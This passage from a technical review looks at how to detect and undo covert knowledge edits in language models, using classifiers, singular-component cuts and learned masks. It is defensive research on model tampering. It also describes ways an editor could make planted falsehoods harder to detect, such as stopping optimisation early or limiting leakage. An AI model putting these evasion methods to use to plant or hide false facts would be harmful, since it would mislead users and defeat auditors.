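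Youssef and colleagues used paraphrases as detection prompts because an auditor wouldn't know the editor's exact wording. They kept only the edits that worked on these paraphrases, which left as few as 127 in one setting. They therefore trained every classifier on 126 examples, 63 edited and 63 unedited, and tested it on equal numbers of each. Classifiers that used only output probabilities did nearly as well with about 50 training examples as with 300.

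### Why edited answers are too confident

ROME and related methods find the value v* by gradient descent, using the negative log probability of the edited object as the loss. This loss keeps falling as the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99, so the optimization continues long after the edited object has become the model's top answer.

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that models give to facts they already knew and to edited facts. Before editing, known facts had an average probability of 0.39 in GPT2-XL, 0.52 in Llama 2 7B and 0.49 in Llama 3 8B. After edits with EMMET, a version of ROME for batches, the edited facts averaged 0.98, 0.92 and 0.99 respectively. The averages for MEMIT ranged from 0.65 to 0.77, and those for AlphaEdit from 0.75 to 0.98. AlphaEdit matched EMMET in GPT2-XL,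 so low confidence probably doesn't explain why EditScope fails on AlphaEdit edits in that model.

An editor can avoid this signal by stopping the edit as soon as the new object is the top answer for all the prompts used in the edit. When Gupta and colleagues did this, the averages fell to between 0.47 and 0.61 for EMMET and to 0.41 or less for MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Stopping early also cut editing time by 39 to 76% and improved the results after 10,000 edits, so an attacker might do it even without trying to hide. Gupta and colleagues don't test whether a classifier still detects such edits.

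High confidence also doesn't prove that somebody changed the weights. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made models give false answers by adding text, possibly hidden from the user, to the prompt. A classifier that used only the ten highest output probabilities detected the changed answers with F1 scores of 83 to 86, although the weights were untouched.

Hidden states can reveal an edit only from the edited layer onwards. Youssef and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each layer's states to find where an edit becomes detectable. With ROME edits in layer 7 of GPT-J, its scores rose above chance at layer 7 or 8. In GPT2-XL, they rose at the edited layer, layer 19.

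The scores peaked in later layers and dipped slightly at the last one. On CounterFact with GPT-J, the next-to-last layer gave an F1 of 90 for ROME and 72 for MEMIT, compared with 85 and 67 for the last. An auditor who doesn't know the edited layer can therefore use the next-to-last layer.

### Detection rates by editing method

Precision is the share of flagged facts that were edited, recall is the share of edited facts that the classifier flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives the lowest and highest F1, in percent, across both models and both data sets.

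| Editing method | Both feature sets | Hidden state only | Probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.7–98.0 | 86.0–96.8 | 89.2–96.4 |
| MEMIT | 74.2–88.7 | 65.3–80.2 | 67.5–86.7 |
| MEND | 53.6–81.4 | 52.5–60.4 | 73.0–81.9 |
| MALMEN | 62.0–76.0 | 48.5–62.6 | 65.2–74.0 |

As a check, Youssef and colleagues trained classifiers on the same facts in the unedited models. These classifiers had F1 scores between 46 and 50, about what guessing would give.

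F1 makes the weaker results look better than they are. On a balanced test set, a classifier that labels every fact as edited gets an F1 of 66.7, because its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%. The score of 76.5 for MEND in GPT-J, from probabilities alone on CounterFact, is also high mainly because of recall. That classifier caught 96% of the edits but also flagged about 55% of the unedited facts. This fits the paper's observation that MEND makes a model more confident about unedited facts.

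Adding features can also make a classifier worse. For MEND edits in GPT2-XL on CounterFact, F1 fell from 73.0 with probabilities alone to 53.6 with both feature sets. Youssef and colleagues suggest there are better ways to combine the two.

### Transfer to other models, facts and editing methods

The classifier needs examples of edited facts, which an auditor with a suspect model doesn't have. Youssef and colleagues therefore trained it on edits they made in the base models and tested it on edits in the instruction-tuned versions. F1 was 91 to 95 for ROME, 71 to 79 for MEMIT and 70 to 76 for MALMEN, about the same as before.

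This test resembles the case of the tampered news summariser if the summariser's base model is public. If no related model is available, the auditor could probably make the training edits in the suspect model itself. A hidden edit already in that model would matter less here than in training a decoder like EditScope, because it would affect few of the training prompts.

A classifier using only output probabilities transferred less reliably. For ROME edits on zsRE, its F1 fell from 92.3 in GPT2-XL to 73.4 in the instruction-tuned version, where it wrongly flagged about half the unedited facts. Instruction tuning may have changed the model's general confidence. On CounterFact, however, F1 didn't fall.

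In a harder test, the training and test facts also came from different data sets. F1 was 83 to 91 for ROME and 70 to 77 for MEMIT. For MALMEN, it was 62 to 64 when the test facts came from zsRE, but on CounterFact it fell to 25.9 in GPT-J and 6.8 in GPT2-XL. A score of 6.8 on a balanced test set means the classifier found at most 7% of the edits. The paper's explanation is that MALMEN makes subtle changes that differ from one data set to the next.

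All these tests used the same editing method for training and testing. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a similar classifier on GPT2-XL in *EditRisk-Bench*, a benchmark for the risks of malicious editing. The classifier detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, but Mao and colleagues conclude that such classifiers need training for each method and generalise poorly to methods they weren't trained on. An auditor could train one classifier per known method, though each would add false alarms.

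GPT2-XL and GPT-J date from 2019 and 2021, so these scores may not hold for newer models. However, Gupta and colleagues measured high probabilities in Llama 3, which suggests that the signal exists there too, even though the edit is harder to see in the weights.

### Identifying the type of edit

In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish fact updates from four harmful kinds of edit: misinformation, bias, offensive content and dangerous advice. A sixth label marked unedited answers. Their data set has 1,432 questions, of which 1,157 have edited answers.

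Li and colleagues edited four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, using FT-M, which retrains one MLP output matrix, GRACE, which adds an external lookup table, and UnKE, which retrains part of a layer. None of these methods is otherwise covered in this reference. To test whether an answer came from an edit, some of their classifiers used hidden states, while others used the question and answer, sometimes with the output probabilities. The average F1 was 0.745, and even the best classifier was wrong about 14% of the time.

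The classifiers may not detect editing at all. UnKE failed almost completely in GPT2-XL, which gave the intended answer to 1.4% of the questions both before and after editing, but a classifier based on hidden states still reached an F1 of 0.81. Li and colleagues argue that failed edits also leave traces. A simpler explanation is that the classifier recognises the topic, since a question about tax fraud suggests dangerous advice and one about a politician's office suggests a fact update. Classifiers given only the question and the answer scored between 0.72 and 0.82, which supports this explanation.

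If these classifiers mainly recognise topics, they would do about as well whatever the editing method, which would also explain why they seem to transfer well between methods. They kept more than 60% of their performance in 111 of 144 comparisons, a better result than Mao and colleagues reported.

Unedited answers were the hardest to identify. On average across models and methods, the text classifier that made the fullest use of output probabilities assigned an edit type to about 31 of some 83 unedited test questions. When Li and colleagues applied their two best classifiers to models that nobody had edited, F1 was below 0.1 in 20 of 24 tests. Part of this drop may come from averaging F1 over classes that no longer occurred, but an auditor couldn't treat a label from these classifiers as evidence of an edit.

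### When edits are rare

Half of the facts in the balanced test sets were edited, whereas an attacker may change a single fact among the many that a model knows. The best result, for ROME edits in GPT-J on zsRE, had a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 97.4%. In a balanced set, these figures determine the false-positive rate, the share of unedited facts that the classifier wrongly flags:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.974 × 0.014 / 0.986 ≈ 1.4%.

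Now suppose that one fact in 10,000 is edited. The classifier misses 2.6% of edits and wrongly flags about 138 of the other 9,999 facts, so a flagged fact has only a 0.7% chance of being an edited one.

A flag multiplies the odds that a fact was edited by recall divided by the false-positive rate. That ratio is about 70 here. The table shows the chance that a flagged fact was edited for different shares of edited facts, both for this result and for two weaker ones from GPT-J.

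| Share of tested facts that are edited | ROME, zsRE | ROME, CounterFact | MEMIT, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.6% | 91.2% | 79.0% |
| 1 in 20 | 79% | 35% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 42% | 9% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

If one fact in 10,000 has been edited, the false-positive rate must be below about 0.01% for a flag to be more likely right than wrong. The published test included only 813 unedited facts, too few to verify such a rate, and the classifier wrongly flagged about eleven of them. Testing several paraphrases of a flagged prompt would probably remove some false alarms, but fewer than if the errors were independent, because a model that is confident about one wording is often confident about another.

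The false-positive rate may also be higher for the facts auditors most want to check. The unedited GPT-J had an accuracy of only 26% on unrelated zsRE questions, so it probably didn't know many of the unedited facts in the test and answered with low confidence. A model answers questions about famous people and places much more confidently, which makes those answers look more like edits. The paper doesn't report a separate rate for well-known facts.

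Checking the answers against a reliable source lets the auditor set aside those that are true. The classifier then has to distinguish planted falsehoods from the model's ordinary mistakes. That may be easier if the model makes most of its mistakes with low confidence, but the published tests don't measure whether it is.

### Choosing which facts to test

Each test takes one short run of the model, so testing 10,000 facts takes little compute. But somebody has to choose the facts, and the tests will miss an edit to any other fact. A shorter list of plausible targets makes a flag more meaningful, as the table shows, as long as the list includes the edited fact.

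Knowing the subject narrows the search considerably. KSTER can identify it, but only with the original model, and an auditor who has that can compare the two models' answers directly. Without the original, the auditor needs another way to identify the subject. A company might worry about false claims regarding its own products, or a newsroom about a particular politician. If the auditor tests thirty relations for one subject and somebody edited one of them, a flag from the best classifier has about a 71% chance of being right.

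If the auditor knows the subject, they can also check whether the edited object appears in answers to other questions about that subject. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this side effect. For example, if an editor makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model may also answer "Steve Jobs" when asked when Microsoft was founded.

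Zhang and colleagues measured this leak in GPT-J. In questions about a different relation of the edited subject, the edited object had an average probability of 0.6% before editing, 54% after a ROME edit and 33% after a MEMIT edit. The correct answer was more probable than the edited object in 80% of cases before a ROME edit and in 7% after it. If a model answers a question about a date with a person's name, that is strong evidence that something is wrong, and an auditor can notice it without a trained classifier.

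The leak can also make the classifier flag several questions about the subject, which leaves the edited relation unclear. The auditor would then have to pick the question for which the repeated answer makes sense. An attacker can weaken the leak with a training constraint that Zhang and colleagues developed to improve editing. For ROME, this constraint reduced the leak from 54% to 10%.

If the auditor knows the edit's object, from EditScope or another source, they can test only the prompts that the model answers with that object. If the object is Paris, for example, they would check everything that the model places in Paris. But the classifier does worse when the edited and unedited facts in the test share an object. For MEMIT edits in GPT-J, F1 fell from 88.7 to 71.3 on zsRE and from 77.9 to 72.8 on CounterFact.

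The zsRE figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 13% to 64% while recall hardly changed, so a flag would raise the odds of an edit by a factor of only 1.4. Youssef and colleagues attribute the decline to the prompts having similar representations. They don't report this test for ROME, where the classifier may perform better. Until someone runs that test, an auditor who knows only the object should probably rely more on checking the answers against a trusted source.

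### What each feature requires

Reading hidden states normally requires a copy of the suspect model, but output probabilities are sometimes available for models on someone else's server. Providers don't return the top 1,000 probabilities, but the top ten are often enough. When Youssef and colleagues used only the top ten, F1 fell by at most 1.5 points for ROME and 4.4 for MEMIT, but it fell by 9.4 for MALMEN in GPT2-XL on CounterFact. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek return the top 20, Grok returns the top eight and Claude returns none.

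The training examples are a bigger obstacle for remote models, because an outsider can't edit the weights to create them. The auditor would need an open model built from the same base, which doesn't exist for many proprietary models. Changes caused by hidden prompt text are easier to study, since the auditor can add such text to their own prompts and record how the probabilities change.

If the provider returns only text, the auditor has to estimate probabilities by sampling. A hundred samples are enough to distinguish a top answer with probability 0.5 from one with probability 0.98, as long as the provider doesn't alter the model's randomness or reuse earlier answers. But they give little information about the less probable answers, which the classifier also uses. The leak into other questions about the subject is easier to check in this situation, because the auditor can see an absurd answer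 in the text.

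## Removing an edit by cutting the largest singular components

An auditor who has the original weights can undo a ROME edit exactly by copying the original matrix back. If the publisher also fine-tuned the model, the auditor can instead subtract only the component of the weight difference that looks like the edit, but this will be inexact if the edit has mixed with the fine-tuning changes.

Without the original weights, the difference between the original and edited matrices can't be computed, so Youssef and colleagues decompose the edited matrix itself and discard its largest singular components. They expect these components to contain the edit because the model can produce the edited object only if it is very prominent in the matrix. The method removes nearly all ROME edits in two GPT models and most in two newer models, but it restores the original answer less often.

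### How the cut works

The auditor replaces the edited matrix with its bottom-rank approximation, which leaves out the k largest singular components. This requires no training or prompts. For editing methods that change several matrices, Youssef and colleagues apply the procedure to all of them at once.

Suppose the original matrix is diag(5, 1, 0), which has these three numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An edit of strength 3 in the third direction turns it into diag(5, 1, 3). The edit is now the second-largest component, so cutting the k largest components removes it only if k is at least 2.

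| Matrix | Output for the edited subject, key (0, 0, 1) | Output for an unrelated subject, key (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, diag(5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
| Edited, diag(5, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (5, 0, 0) |
| Cut with k = 1, diag(0, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Cut with k = 2, diag(0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Cutting only the largest singular component deletes content about an unrelated subject and leaves the edit in place. Cutting the two largest removes the edit and restores the edited subject's original output, but the unrelated subject's output is still lost.

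The right k here is one more than the number of original components larger than the edit. With a strength of 6, the edit would be the largest component, and cutting it alone would restore the original matrix exactly. With a strength of 0.5, it would be the smallest, and removing it would take k = 3, which cuts all three components and leaves a matrix of zeros.

ROME edits are concentrated in the first singular component in GPT2-XL but spread over several in Llama 3, so the auditor will probably need to cut more components (a larger k) for Llama 3.

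### Results for ROME edits

Youssef and colleagues tested the cut on 310 ROME edits, ten from each of 31 CounterFact relations. They tested one edit at a time and varied k from 0 to 15. Besides reversal and editing accuracy, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and the repaired model. If the original model gives a token probability p and the repaired one gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p (log p − log q) over all tokens. It is zero when both models give every token the same probability.

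The table shows the results at the k with the highest reversal accuracy. Accuracies are in percent.

| Model | Reversal accuracy at k = 1 | Best reversal accuracy | Best k | Editing accuracy at best k | KL divergence, before and after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 11 | 1.3 | 6.04, 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 14 | 2.3 | 11.57, 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 15 | 6.5 | 10.07, 0.60 |
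| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 13 | 26.1 | 8.99, 1.62 |

Cutting the largest singular component has roughly the effect expected from the position of the edits. It restores the original next token for 87% of prompts in GPT2-XL but only 5% in Llama 3, where 95% of the edits remain. In GPT-J, the second cut has the largest effect, lowering editing accuracy from 61% to 7%.

Removal works least well on Qwen2.5, where editing accuracy falls only from 43% at k = 2 to 25% at k = 15. Some of its edits probably lie further down the list of components. Youssef and colleagues did not try a larger k for ROME, so it is also unknown whether Llama 3 would improve beyond its 80%.

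The results for r-ROME are within about one percentage point of these. On facts from Yago, the best reversal accuracy was 97% for GPT2-XL, 84% for GPT-J and 73% for Llama 3.

### When the original answer does not return

Removing the edit does not always restore the original answer. At the best k, the output is neither the edited object nor the original next token for about 4% of prompts with GPT2-XL, 11% with Qwen2.5, 14% with Llama 3 and 18% with GPT-J.

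One reason is that a component can contain both the edit and part of the original association, as in the earlier Eiffel Tower example, where the cut removed Rome without restoring Paris. The cut may also remove components that don't contain the edit but helped to produce the original answer. GPT2-XL originally placed National Highway 45 in Georgia. An edit changed the answer to Venezuela, and the repair changed it to Mexico. When asked for the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship, Llama 3 originally answered Canadian. An edit changed the answer to Belgian, and the repair changed it to American.

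In other failures, the repaired model's answer means nearly the same as the original's. The original GPT2-XL generated "soccer player" as David Beckham's profession, and the repaired model generated "footballer". This counts as a failure because reversal accuracy compares only the next token.

The same rule also makes some results look better than they are. For a prompt about Malha's location, the original GPT-J gave "the state of São" and the repaired model gave "the north of the country". Both continuations begin with "the", so they count as a match. Some prompts also don't elicit the fact. When prompted for the creator of the Core 2 processor, both the original and the repaired Llama 3 continue with "the same team that brought". Agreement on such a prompt shows that the edited object, Apple, no longer appears, but not that the model can again name the processor's maker.

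KL divergence adds detail to reversal accuracy because it uses all the probabilities. GPT-J and Llama 3 have the same best reversal accuracy, but the remaining divergence averages 0.22 in GPT-J (standard deviation 0.25) and 0.60 in Llama 3 (standard deviation 1.78). In many of GPT-J's misses, a small shift in probability was probably enough to change the top token. The figures for Llama 3 suggest that the original outputs were recovered well for most prompts and hardly at all for a few.

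### MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Youssef and colleagues also applied the cut to edits that change several matrices, and to 1,000 facts edited in a single batch or in ten successive batches of 100. The table gives the best reversal accuracy, with the k that achieved it in brackets. For the large batches, they excluded failed edits and tried only every fifth k to save computing time.

| Method and model | One edit | 1,000 edits in one batch | 1,000 edits in ten batches |
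|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT2-XL | 74% (1) | – | – |
| MEND, GPT-J | 71% (1) | – | – |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | – | – | 81% (750) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | – | 59% (105) | 59% (125) |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 75% (54) | 67% (490) | – |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 55% (33) | 47% (1,065) | 49% (565) |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 81% (475) | 81% (550) | 81% (465) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64% (2,162) | 63% (1,065) | 62% (1,165) |

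For MEND, cutting only the largest singular component of each matrix (k = 1) removes almost every edit, and cutting more does harm. In GPT-J, reversal accuracy falls from 71% at k = 1 to 11% at k = 2, then climbs back to 55% by k = 15. Accuracy probably falls because the first cut removes the edit and the second removes something the model needs from each of the six matrices. The partial recovery is harder to explain, but it shows that the effect of increasing k is not always gradual.

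Reversing MEMIT edits requires removing more components. In Mistral 7B, 49% of single edits survive at k = 15, and the best result comes at k = 54. A batch of 1,000 independent facts can add as many as 1,000 new directions to a matrix, yet the best result in GPT-J comes from removing only 105 components. The edits probably share some strong directions, so removing those weakens many edits at once.

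AlphaEdit requires by far the deepest cuts for a single edit. The edited matrices of GPT2-XL have at most 1,600 components, so k = 475 removes the largest 30%. In Llama 3, k = 2,162 removes more than half of the 4,096 components, starting with the largest. Youssef and colleagues attribute the deeper cuts to AlphaEdit's projection, which makes edits less pronounced.

After such a cut, 64% of the original next tokens return. Youssef and colleagues hypothesize that the small components still encode the original object. Much of the answer may instead come from layers that the edit never touched, once the edited matrices are too weak to interfere. Setting the edited matrices to zero would test this. If about as many original answers returned, the small components would explain little of the recovery.

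The best k for AlphaEdit in Llama 3 is twice as large for one edit as for a batch of 1,000. If k measured how much editing there is to remove, we would expect it to be larger for the batch. Accuracy probably changes so little over a wide range of k that chance determines which k is best.

### Choosing k without the original outputs

Youssef and colleagues write in their abstract that the method works "without access to any information about the edit". The calculation itself doesn't use the edit's subject, relation or object, but in their problem statement they assume the auditor knows which matrix was edited. An auditor with only the suspect model has to find that out first. The auditor must also choose k, and the best values above come from comparing repaired models with the original model's outputs on prompts about the edited facts. In the intended situation, the auditor has neither those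 outputs nor those prompts.

For ROME, choosing k separately for each model improves reversal accuracy only slightly. With k = 15 in all four models, accuracy is 93.9% for GPT2-XL, 78.7% for GPT-J, 80.0% for Llama 3 and 62.6% for Qwen2.5. Each figure is at most 1.3 percentage points, or four edits out of 310, below the accuracy with that model's best k.

A k chosen on one set of facts also works reasonably well on another. On Yago, the best values of k for CounterFact would have given 97% for GPT2-XL, 79% for GPT-J and 71% for Llama 3, compared with the best possible 97%, 84% and 73%. The largest gap, for GPT-J, seems to amount to four facts, since the percentages imply a sample of 70.

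The bigger problem is that the auditor can't tell from the suspect weights alone which editing method somebody used, and so doesn't know how many components to cut. Cutting the 15 largest would leave half of the MEMIT edits in Mistral 7B. For MEND in GPT-J, it would restore 16 percentage points fewer answers than cutting only the largest.

Cutting many components may be a reasonable default, at least for GPT2-XL. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, used bottom-rank approximations as a stand-in for the missing original model. They edited 100 facts at a time with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit or SimIE, which adapts single-edit methods such as ROME to long sequences of edits. For GPT2-XL, they set k to 256. The next token then matched the original model's on 95% of CounterFact prompts for ROME, 97% for SimIE, and 83% each for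 MEMIT and AlphaEdit. These results are about as good as those Youssef and colleagues obtained with the best k for each method.

The comparison is only approximate, because Jiang and colleagues used paraphrased prompts, and some edits don't change the model's answers to those. In their CounterFact tests, the edited models already agreed with the originals on 18 to 47% of prompts before any repair. The results were weaker for larger models. For AlphaEdit in Llama 3, agreement rose only from 26% to 51% on CounterFact and reached 44% on zsRE.

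The auditor could also calibrate k on the suspect model. They would record the model's answers to a few hundred prompts, edit those facts, apply the cut with different values of k, and find which value best restores the recorded answers. The hidden edit would hardly interfere, because it affects few other prompts. The auditor would have to repeat this for each plausible editing method and then choose a compromise value of k. Neither group of researchers tested this procedure.

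If the auditor suspects a particular answer, they can raise k step by step and see when the answer changes. A new answer that stays the same over many values of k is a better candidate for the original than one that appears only once. But a true answer can also change if the cut removes components it depends on, so a change doesn't prove that somebody edited the fact.

### What else the cut removes

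In the worked case, the cut that removed the edit also removed the largest component that was not part of the edit. To check for this kind of damage, Youssef and colleagues tested edited Llama 3 models before and after cutting 15 components, using six standard tests that cover grammar, paraphrases, inference, sentiment and general knowledge. The repaired models scored about the same as the edited ones, and their scores varied less from edit to edit.

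This comparison doesn't include the original model, although an auditor would most want to know how close the repaired model is to it. Jiang and colleagues also compare their repaired models with edited ones, but they made the repairs with their own selective method instead of the full cut.

Mao and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B Instruct before and after ROME edits that planted misinformation, and its scores on four benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. If a repaired model scores about the same as an edited one, it should also score close to the original on such tests. This evidence is indirect, because a direct comparison of repaired and original models is missing.

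However, general benchmarks can miss a fact deleted by the repair as easily as one planted by the edit. A better check would compare the original and repaired models on many unedited facts, especially those about subjects similar to the edited one, as CounterFact already does for edits. Youssef and colleagues measure reversal only on the facts they edited.

The instability test includes one measurement on clean weights. Unedited matrices averaged just under 1.4 distinct continuations per passage, which implies that at least 63% of the Wikipedia passages continued identically at every k from 0 to 15. For the rest, up to 37%, at least one cut changed the next five tokens. An auditor who cuts the wrong layer would therefore alter a noticeable share of the model's ordinary output without removing any edit. Removing an AlphaEdit edit requires cutting several hundred components, which could do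 more harm, but the test doesn't cover cuts that large.

The cut also removes useful edits, such as a publisher's corrections, along with malicious ones. After Jiang and colleagues applied it to models with 100 ROME edits from CounterFact, the repaired models matched the edited ones on only 21 to 31% of the edited facts the researchers had wanted to keep.

### The claim that weight edits are hard to revert

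Mao and colleagues are more pessimistic in *EditRisk-Bench*. They write that weight edits are "difficult to revert without access to original model states" and describe existing reversal methods as either unstable or infeasible.

Mao and colleagues' statement about edits to the weights is an assumption, though it may have seemed plausible. Their experiment tested whether further changes to the prompt could undo false facts that an attacker had inserted through text in the prompt. This worked in part, and better in larger models, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers set up the prompts. They describe no attempt to reverse edits to the weights, and they don't cite the bottom-rank method.

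The statement is correct if it refers to exact restoration. The cut never recovers the original matrix, and even in the best case, ROME in GPT2-XL, about one in twenty original answers doesn't return. If it means that an auditor without the original can do little about an edit, the experiments by Youssef and colleagues contradict it. Their results cover versions of the same open models that the benchmark uses. "Difficult" is the wrong word for ROME edits in GPT2-XL, but it is a fairer description of Qwen2.5, where a quarter of ROME edits remain after the cut and only 55% of the original answers return for MEMIT edits.

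## Removing chosen edits with masks, gates, counter-edits and further training

Cutting the largest singular components also removes any corrections the publisher made. A more selective repair must restore the original answer to one question and leave other edits alone. This should be easier if the original fact is still in the model and the edit only suppresses it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that ROME and MEMIT edits work this way.

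### Signs that the original fact survives

Earlier research suggests that transformers can retrieve a fact along several routes, yet ROME replaces the answer by changing a single layer. To find out how, Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate vectors into scores for words. They measured how much each MLP and attention block adds to the answer's score.

In GPT2-XL, the edited layer's contribution was 35 times its normal size (4.55 instead of 0.13), and attention blocks in later layers added much more than usual. In the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the edited layer's contribution grew only modestly, but attention spiked in layers 19 to 21. In both models, the later MLPs contributed about as much for edited facts as for original ones. Holmov and colleagues conclude that these MLPs still process the original fact, and that the model outputs the edited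 fact because attention favours the edit's amplified signal, an effect they call over-attention.

Prompts alone sometimes bring the original answer back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if it works on ordinary prompts but fails when certain text comes first. They tried three kinds of text: a short Wikipedia summary of the original object, the original object's name repeated several times, and a question such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?" The table shows how often, in percent, Llama 3 8B Instruct then returned to the original answer on facts from CounterFact.

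| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated name | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| MEND | 35 | 34 | 34 |
| AlphaEdit | 73 | 68 | 35 |

These figures overstate how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already returned to the original answer. They didn't use AlphaEdit to select cases, which makes its high figures more striking. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, AlphaEdit's edits reverted less often than ROME's with all three kinds of text.

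All three texts also contain the original answer, so the model may be copying it from the prompt. Xie and colleagues traced the effect to certain attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) in later layers. Switching these heads off in the ROME-edited Llama model lowered the original answer's average probability from 57% to 36%. But switching off heads that copy words from the prompt would also lower it. Putting a third, equally wrong answer in the added text would help separate copying from recall.

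Attention in later layers supports the edit in one paper and the original answer in the other. It may just pass on whichever answer is more prominent in the text and the earlier layers.

### One mask for many edits

If all edits depend on the same weights, deleting those weights should undo even edits that nobody has identified. Holmov and colleagues test this with a binary mask, a grid the same shape as the edited matrix, with a one for each weight to keep and a zero for each weight to delete. Like the cut, the mask deletes a weight's pre-edit value along with the edit's contribution.

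They train a single mask on many edited matrices by minimising

L = β · KL + max(0, s − 0.1) + max(0, 3 − log(p / q)).

- The KL divergence between the original and the masked model, with a weight β of 3.26, discourages changes to general behaviour.
- The share of deleted weights is s. The second term penalises a mask that deletes more than 10% of the matrix.
- The masked model gives the original object probability p and the edited object probability q. The third term disappears once the original object is about 20 times as probable as the edited one, since e³ ≈ 20.

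Gradient descent can't adjust ones and zeros directly, so the mask holds values between 0 and 1 during training. Holmov and colleagues then round these values to 0 or 1, using a threshold that balances the number of deleted weights against the number of reversed edits.

For ROME, they trained on 3,000 single edits from ten CounterFact relations and tested on 1,700 others from the same relations. For MEMIT, they trained on one batch of 1,000 edits, tested on another, and masked only the last edited layer. The table shows the results for unseen edits. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

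| Method and model | Weights deleted | Original object more probable than edited | Same next token as original model | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
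| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

Without the mask, the original object was the more probable one in at most 7% of cases. The mask raised this to between 82% and 90% on the training edits. On relations not used in training, the ROME mask reached 77% in GPT2-XL but only 59% in Llama 3.2.

For ROME, the mask is not clearly better than cutting components, which restored 94% of next tokens in GPT2-XL and 63% in Qwen2.5 7B without any training, although the two methods were tested on different facts. The mask has a greater advantage for MEMIT, where it deletes less than 1% of all edited weights in GPT2-XL. However, each batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits produces only one matrix per layer, so this evidence comes from far fewer weight changes than facts.

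The mask's effect on general ability is mixed. It repaired much of the considerable damage that ROME edits did to GPT2-XL, in one case lowering perplexity from 21.8 million to 55. But with MEMIT edits in Llama 3.2, the mask did more harm than the edits, leaving perplexity 32% above the original.

Training the mask requires the original matrix to make the edits, and the original model's outputs for the loss. An auditor without them could get the mask from somebody else, or make the training edits in the suspect model. Editing the suspect model probably wouldn't work for EditScope, but it might for a mask. If the hidden edit depends on the same weights as the training edits, deleting those weights should remove it too. Holmov and colleagues don't test this.

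### How strong the case for over-attention is

The masked models no longer show the surge in attention. Holmov and colleagues take this as direct evidence that over-attention is the mechanism behind edits. But attention contributions would fall after any repair that removes the edit's signal, whether or not attention had behaved abnormally. ROME makes its change at the subject's last token, and the model predicts the answer at the prompt's last token. When other words separate the two, only attention can carry the information across. A more direct test would leave the edit in place and limit only the attention.

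Holmov and colleagues also applied the mask while making new edits, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. This shows that the deleted weights matter for editing but are not necessary for every edit, since more than a third still succeed. They don't report a comparison with a random mask of the same size, which would show how much of the drop comes from damaging the layer in general.

One proposed use of the mask is to lock a model against editing. This offers little protection for a model that anyone can download, because an attacker can replace the deleted weights or edit another layer.

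One of the probability measurements also looks wrong. In GPT2-XL, the average probability of the answer rose from 0.045 for original facts to 0.87 for ROME-edited ones. In Llama 3.2, it rose only from 0.00002 to 0.0002, although editing changed the model's top token in more than 99% of cases. An object with a probability of 0.0002 could hardly be the model's answer. The measurement may have used the wrong token, such as the object's name without the space before it. The same error could also affect the second results column for Llama in the table above, but not the next-token agreement.

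Simpler ways of deleting weights suggest another explanation for why the mask works. Deleting the 30% of weights that the edit changed most made the original object more probable in over 90% of cases. Deleting the largest weights in the edited matrix, regardless of how much the edit changed them, also worked, but required deleting about 40% of the weights in GPT2-XL and 50% in Llama 3.2. Resetting the same weights to their pre-edit values was far less effective than deleting them.

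If the deletion worked only by removing the edit, resetting the weights should have worked about as well. Deletion probably also lets untouched layers supply the answer, as deep cuts may do for AlphaEdit edits. Only 18% of the weights that the learned mask deletes are among those that ROME changed strongly, so the mask may partly work in the same way. These results still support the view that the original fact survives somewhere in the model, but they don't support the view that every edit uses one special set of weights.

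### Gates on the singular vectors

The mask removes every edit it can, whereas Jiang and colleagues try to reverse only the edits to facts on an auditor's list and keep all others. They assume an earlier detection step has produced this list. They hypothesize that each edit occupies only a few entries of the largest singular vectors, so it can be removed without discarding whole components.

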